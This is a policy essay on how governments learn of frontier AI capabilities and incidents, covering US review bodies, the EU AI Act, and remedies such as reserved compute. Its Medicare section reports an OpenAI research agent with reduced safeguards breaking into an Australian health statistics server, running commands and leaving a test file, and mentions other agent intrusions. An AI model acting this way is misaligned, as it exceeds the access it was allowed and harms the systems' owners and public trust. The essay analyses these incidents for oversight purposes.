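Trump's June order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), has the NSA's director decide whether a model's hacking ability passes a classified threshold. If it does, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before sharing the model with other "trusted partners", whom officials help choose. The order expressly rules out using this process to create a licensing requirement.

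Thirty days might be long enough to repair a web browser, but the Pentagon needs about two years to plan a programme. The threshold also covers only cyber ability. A model that was no better at hacking but much better at planning military logistics would not meet it, though it might matter just as much to the armed forces.

Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that officials would not say when companies would start to use the review. The White House still hadn't published the rules on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). Keeping the threshold secret makes sense, since publishing it would show rival countries which skills the NSA fears, but that doesn't explain why the procedure must be secret too. The order also gives no criteria for choosing trusted partners, according to Mondaq.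 Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, warned that officials could use their role against companies in conflict with the administration, according to Tom's Hardware.

The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has been testing models for longer and covers biological and chemical weapons as well as cyberattacks. Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* reports that CAISI has agreements with Google, Microsoft, xAI, OpenAI and Anthropic, and had completed more than 40 assessments by May 2026. Developers often give it versions with weaker safeguards, or none, so that testers can see what a model can do. Experts from other agencies can join the tests through a joint task force, according to News Ghana's *US Government to Test Google, Microsoft and xAI Models Before Launch*. These tests are probably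 the government's best source of advance knowledge. But Congress has not given the centre permanent legal standing, and ARY News' *Trump administration to ask US AI firms to voluntarily submit models* (2026) notes that details of the May agreements later disappeared from the department's website.

The administration created two more bodies in October. The Super Intelligence Force, which Trump announced on 4 October, brings together Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, who leads it, and three other officials:

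- Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission
- Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who negotiated with Anthropic
- Scott Kupor, head of the federal personnel office

The group Trump announced to study AI answers to him and his chief of staff, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). Crowell & Moring writes that the group has 120 days to consult companies, religious organisations and others and to report on AI's risks and opportunities. The report is therefore due at the start of February 2027. Officials can learn through consultation what companies are willing to discuss, but Trump did not announce any power to make companies disclose more.

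The Justice Department set up its own task force in a memorandum of 13 October. According to National Law Review (2026), the task force organises criminal and civil cases that involve AI, advises prosecutors, proposes legislation and acts as the department's contact with the Force. Prosecutors may have to notify it before they open an investigation or bring charges, which could slow them down. The task force will mostly learn about misuse after it has happened. It may also struggle with accidents, because the main federal law against hacking targets people who break into computers intentionally.

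The European Union's AI Act requires developers to notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass 10²⁵ calculations in training. Companies plan their compute in advance, so the Commission can hear about a model before its training is finished. Developers of these models must also test them, protect them from theft and report serious incidents without undue delay. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers that don't comply. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have also signed a voluntary code under which signatories are expected to make a first report on a serious cybersecurity breach within five days.

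These duties give European officials a right to be informed, which the American order doesn't provide. But the amount of compute is only a rough guide to what a model can do, and the reports go to regulators, not defence ministries. The law also applies mainly to models on the European market, so it may not cover an agent that a company uses only for its own tests. Some American states require reports of critical incidents, as Crowell & Moring notes, but Congress has not passed a national law.

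### The Medicare case

An AI agent is a model that can carry out a task over many steps, for example by searching websites and running programs. In OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face and the four intrusions that Anthropic reported, agents reached other organisations' systems during tests. The clearest record of how a government learns of such an event comes from Australia, where a minister released almost 100 pages of official emails and text messages. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* uses them to reconstruct what happened.

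In June 2026 OpenAI asked an internal agent, which lacked the usual safeguards of its public models, to research medical spending. The agent tried and failed to get non-public data from one Australian health agency, then turned to a website with statistics on Medicare, the national health insurance scheme. It found a way to run commands on the site's server through the public reporting page, without an account or password. It read parts of the site's program files and settings and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records.

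| Date in 2026 | What happened | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaks into the Medicare statistics site | 0 |
| 12 August | OpenAI's security team has recorded the breach by this date | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails a mailbox that takes security tips from the public | 83 |
| 11 September | Government staff find the email in a daily check | 84 |
| 15 September | Staff confirm the fault, tell Australia's digital intelligence agency and take the site offline | 88 |
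| 19 September | The prime minister's office and the AI Safety Institute hear about it | 92 |
| 24 September | Australians learn of it from Prime Minister Anthony Albanese | 97 |

Apparently nobody knew about the breach for up to 54 days. OpenAI then knew for at least 29 days before the Australian government did, and officials took another nine days to tell the prime minister's office. OpenAI explained that it had been "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, later told a parliamentary inquiry that the company should have given partial information sooner. He also agreed that the breach might never have come to light without the company's email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*.

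OpenAI could also influence when the public found out about the incident. On 18 September a member of a minister's staff noticed that OpenAI had just disclosed six other incidents and asked whether it would disclose this one next. The head of cybersecurity at the agency that runs Medicare said he would ask OpenAI not to publish anything without the government's agreement.

After an OpenAI agent hacked an Australian Medicare web portal, Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles called the impact "relatively minor", according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. The site held statistics, and the agent did little there. But Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) describes the breach as possibly the first known case of an AI agent hacking a government website, and more cases may emerge. OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations worldwide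 about incidents with its agents. It found the Medicare breach by searching billions of past test and training runs, and by the time of the inquiry it was spending more than $500,000 a day on the search. Governments can't do this search themselves because the companies hold the records.

### When an accident looks like an attack

If Australian investigators had noticed the intrusion in June, they would have seen an intruder try and fail to get into one government health agency, break into another before dawn, and leave a file there to test its access. A spy might do the same. The investigators could perhaps have traced the intruder to an American company, but they still would not have known why it broke in. Spies use AI tools too, including a Chinese group that ran an espionage campaign with Anthropic's coding assistant.

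Australia is an ally, so its officials could ask Washington for an explanation. If the agent had broken into a Chinese ministry instead, American officials would have known nothing about the intrusion and could truthfully have denied involvement. But many Chinese military researchers regard American technology companies as an extension of the state, and Beijing would have had trouble telling whether the denial was true.

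Sarah Kreps thinks the main danger is a long period when countries miscalculate because they are unsure what their rivals can do (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, 2025). She suggests that faster, more open development might be safer. In the same collection, Miles Brundage replies that speed is itself a danger, because competition leads companies and countries to neglect safety. The Medicare case gives each some support, since OpenAI let an agent with reduced safeguards loose on the internet and the government did not know about it for 83 days. Karl Mueller, also in the collection, adds that leaders act on what they believe about a rival's AI, whether or not it is true, and that victims may struggle to prove who carried out a cyberattack.

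On 25 September 2026, the day after Australians learned of the Medicare breach, the White House announced that the United States and China would set up a channel for AI incidents. A quick call might stop an accident from becoming a crisis, but Washington can only report what it knows. If the breach had happened in China and OpenAI had told American officials when it told Australia, the call would have come almost three months late.

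In 1971, the United States and the Soviet Union promised to notify each other immediately of accidents that might set off a nuclear weapon. Both governments owned and guarded their weapons, so they could expect to be among the first to know. A similar channel between the United States and China for AI incidents would be harder to set up, because companies in both countries would need to tell their own governments within days. It would also need evidence, because Beijing might not accept Washington's word without the company's records of what the AI agent did. Those records could reveal a good deal about how the model works, so the company might not want to share them.

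### Remedies

Governments can reduce their dependence in several ways, though each one deals with only part of the problem.

| Remedy | What it helps with | Main cost | What would show that it works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several suppliers | One company refusing, failing or withdrawing a model | Building and testing everything for more than one model | Military units switch models in a surprise exercise and still do the job |
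| Reserved compute | Shortages in a crisis | Paying for capacity that may sit idle | The provider delivers the promised chips within the agreed time |
| Government copies of models | A supplier cutting off access | More places from which a spy could steal the weights | The copy runs for a month without the developer's help |
| Evaluators inside companies | Late knowledge of abilities and accidents | Companies' secrets, and a shortage of independent experts | Officials hear of incidents within days, and their forecasts improve |

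The Pentagon already has several suppliers, and it replaced Claude in most of its work within months. But they all depend heavily on chips from Nvidia and TSMC and on a few cloud companies, so a war over Taiwan could affect all of them at once. A second supplier is also of little use if the military's software works with only one model.

The armed forces have long had a similar arrangement for aircraft, the Civil Reserve Air Fleet, in which airlines promise to provide planes in an emergency in return for government business in peacetime. The Pentagon used it to move troops for the Gulf War in 1990 and 1991. Reserved compute could work the same way. OpenAI's contract with Oracle averages $60 billion a year, so reserving 1% as much capacity at the same price would cost $600 million a year. That is about what the Pentagon spent on all its identifiable AI contracts in 2024, and a lot to pay for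 machines that might sit idle. Unlike a particular model, though, computing capacity makes sense to buy on a two-year budget, because it can run whichever model is best when it is needed.

A government copy of a model solves the most immediate supply problem. The Pentagon's copies of Claude, for example, kept working during its dispute with Anthropic. But a copy becomes outdated. If the length of tasks that models can complete doubles every four months, the best new model can handle tasks eight times as long as a year-old copy can. The old copy would keep existing systems running but wouldn't help the armed forces match a rival with a newer model.

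Evaluators inside companies could give planners the earliest warning, because they could see a model while the developer was still training it. Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to admit outside evaluators, but those evaluators would not necessarily work for the government or report to it. They might also have missed the Medicare breach, which OpenAI's own staff took weeks to find. They would need access to records of what agents do, computing power to search them, and permission to tell officials what they found.

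Governments may also struggle to find qualified evaluators. Collin Burns, who had worked at both Anthropic and OpenAI, moved across the country and gave up shares in Anthropic to run CAISI. He lost the job after four days, and Tom's Hardware cites a report that White House officials were worried about his ties to Anthropic. People who understand frontier models well have usually worked for the companies that build them, so a government that distrusts them will have few evaluators to choose from.

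None of these remedies lets officials control the timing of a release. That would require a legal power to delay it, and the June order says that nothing in its review process authorises a permit requirement. A president could still improvise, as Trump's administration did with Fable and Mythos in June, but that gives planners and companies very little warning.

Notification times would be the easiest to check, because each incident has dates. In the Medicare case, OpenAI took at least 29 days after recording the breach to tell the government. Under the European code's five-day limit for serious breaches, OpenAI would have had to report by 17 August if the breach had counted as serious. Australia is considering a law that would require companies to report AI-related cyber incidents. If it passes one, the next incident will show whether a legal duty makes companies report faster, and whether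 officials pass on the news in less than nine days.
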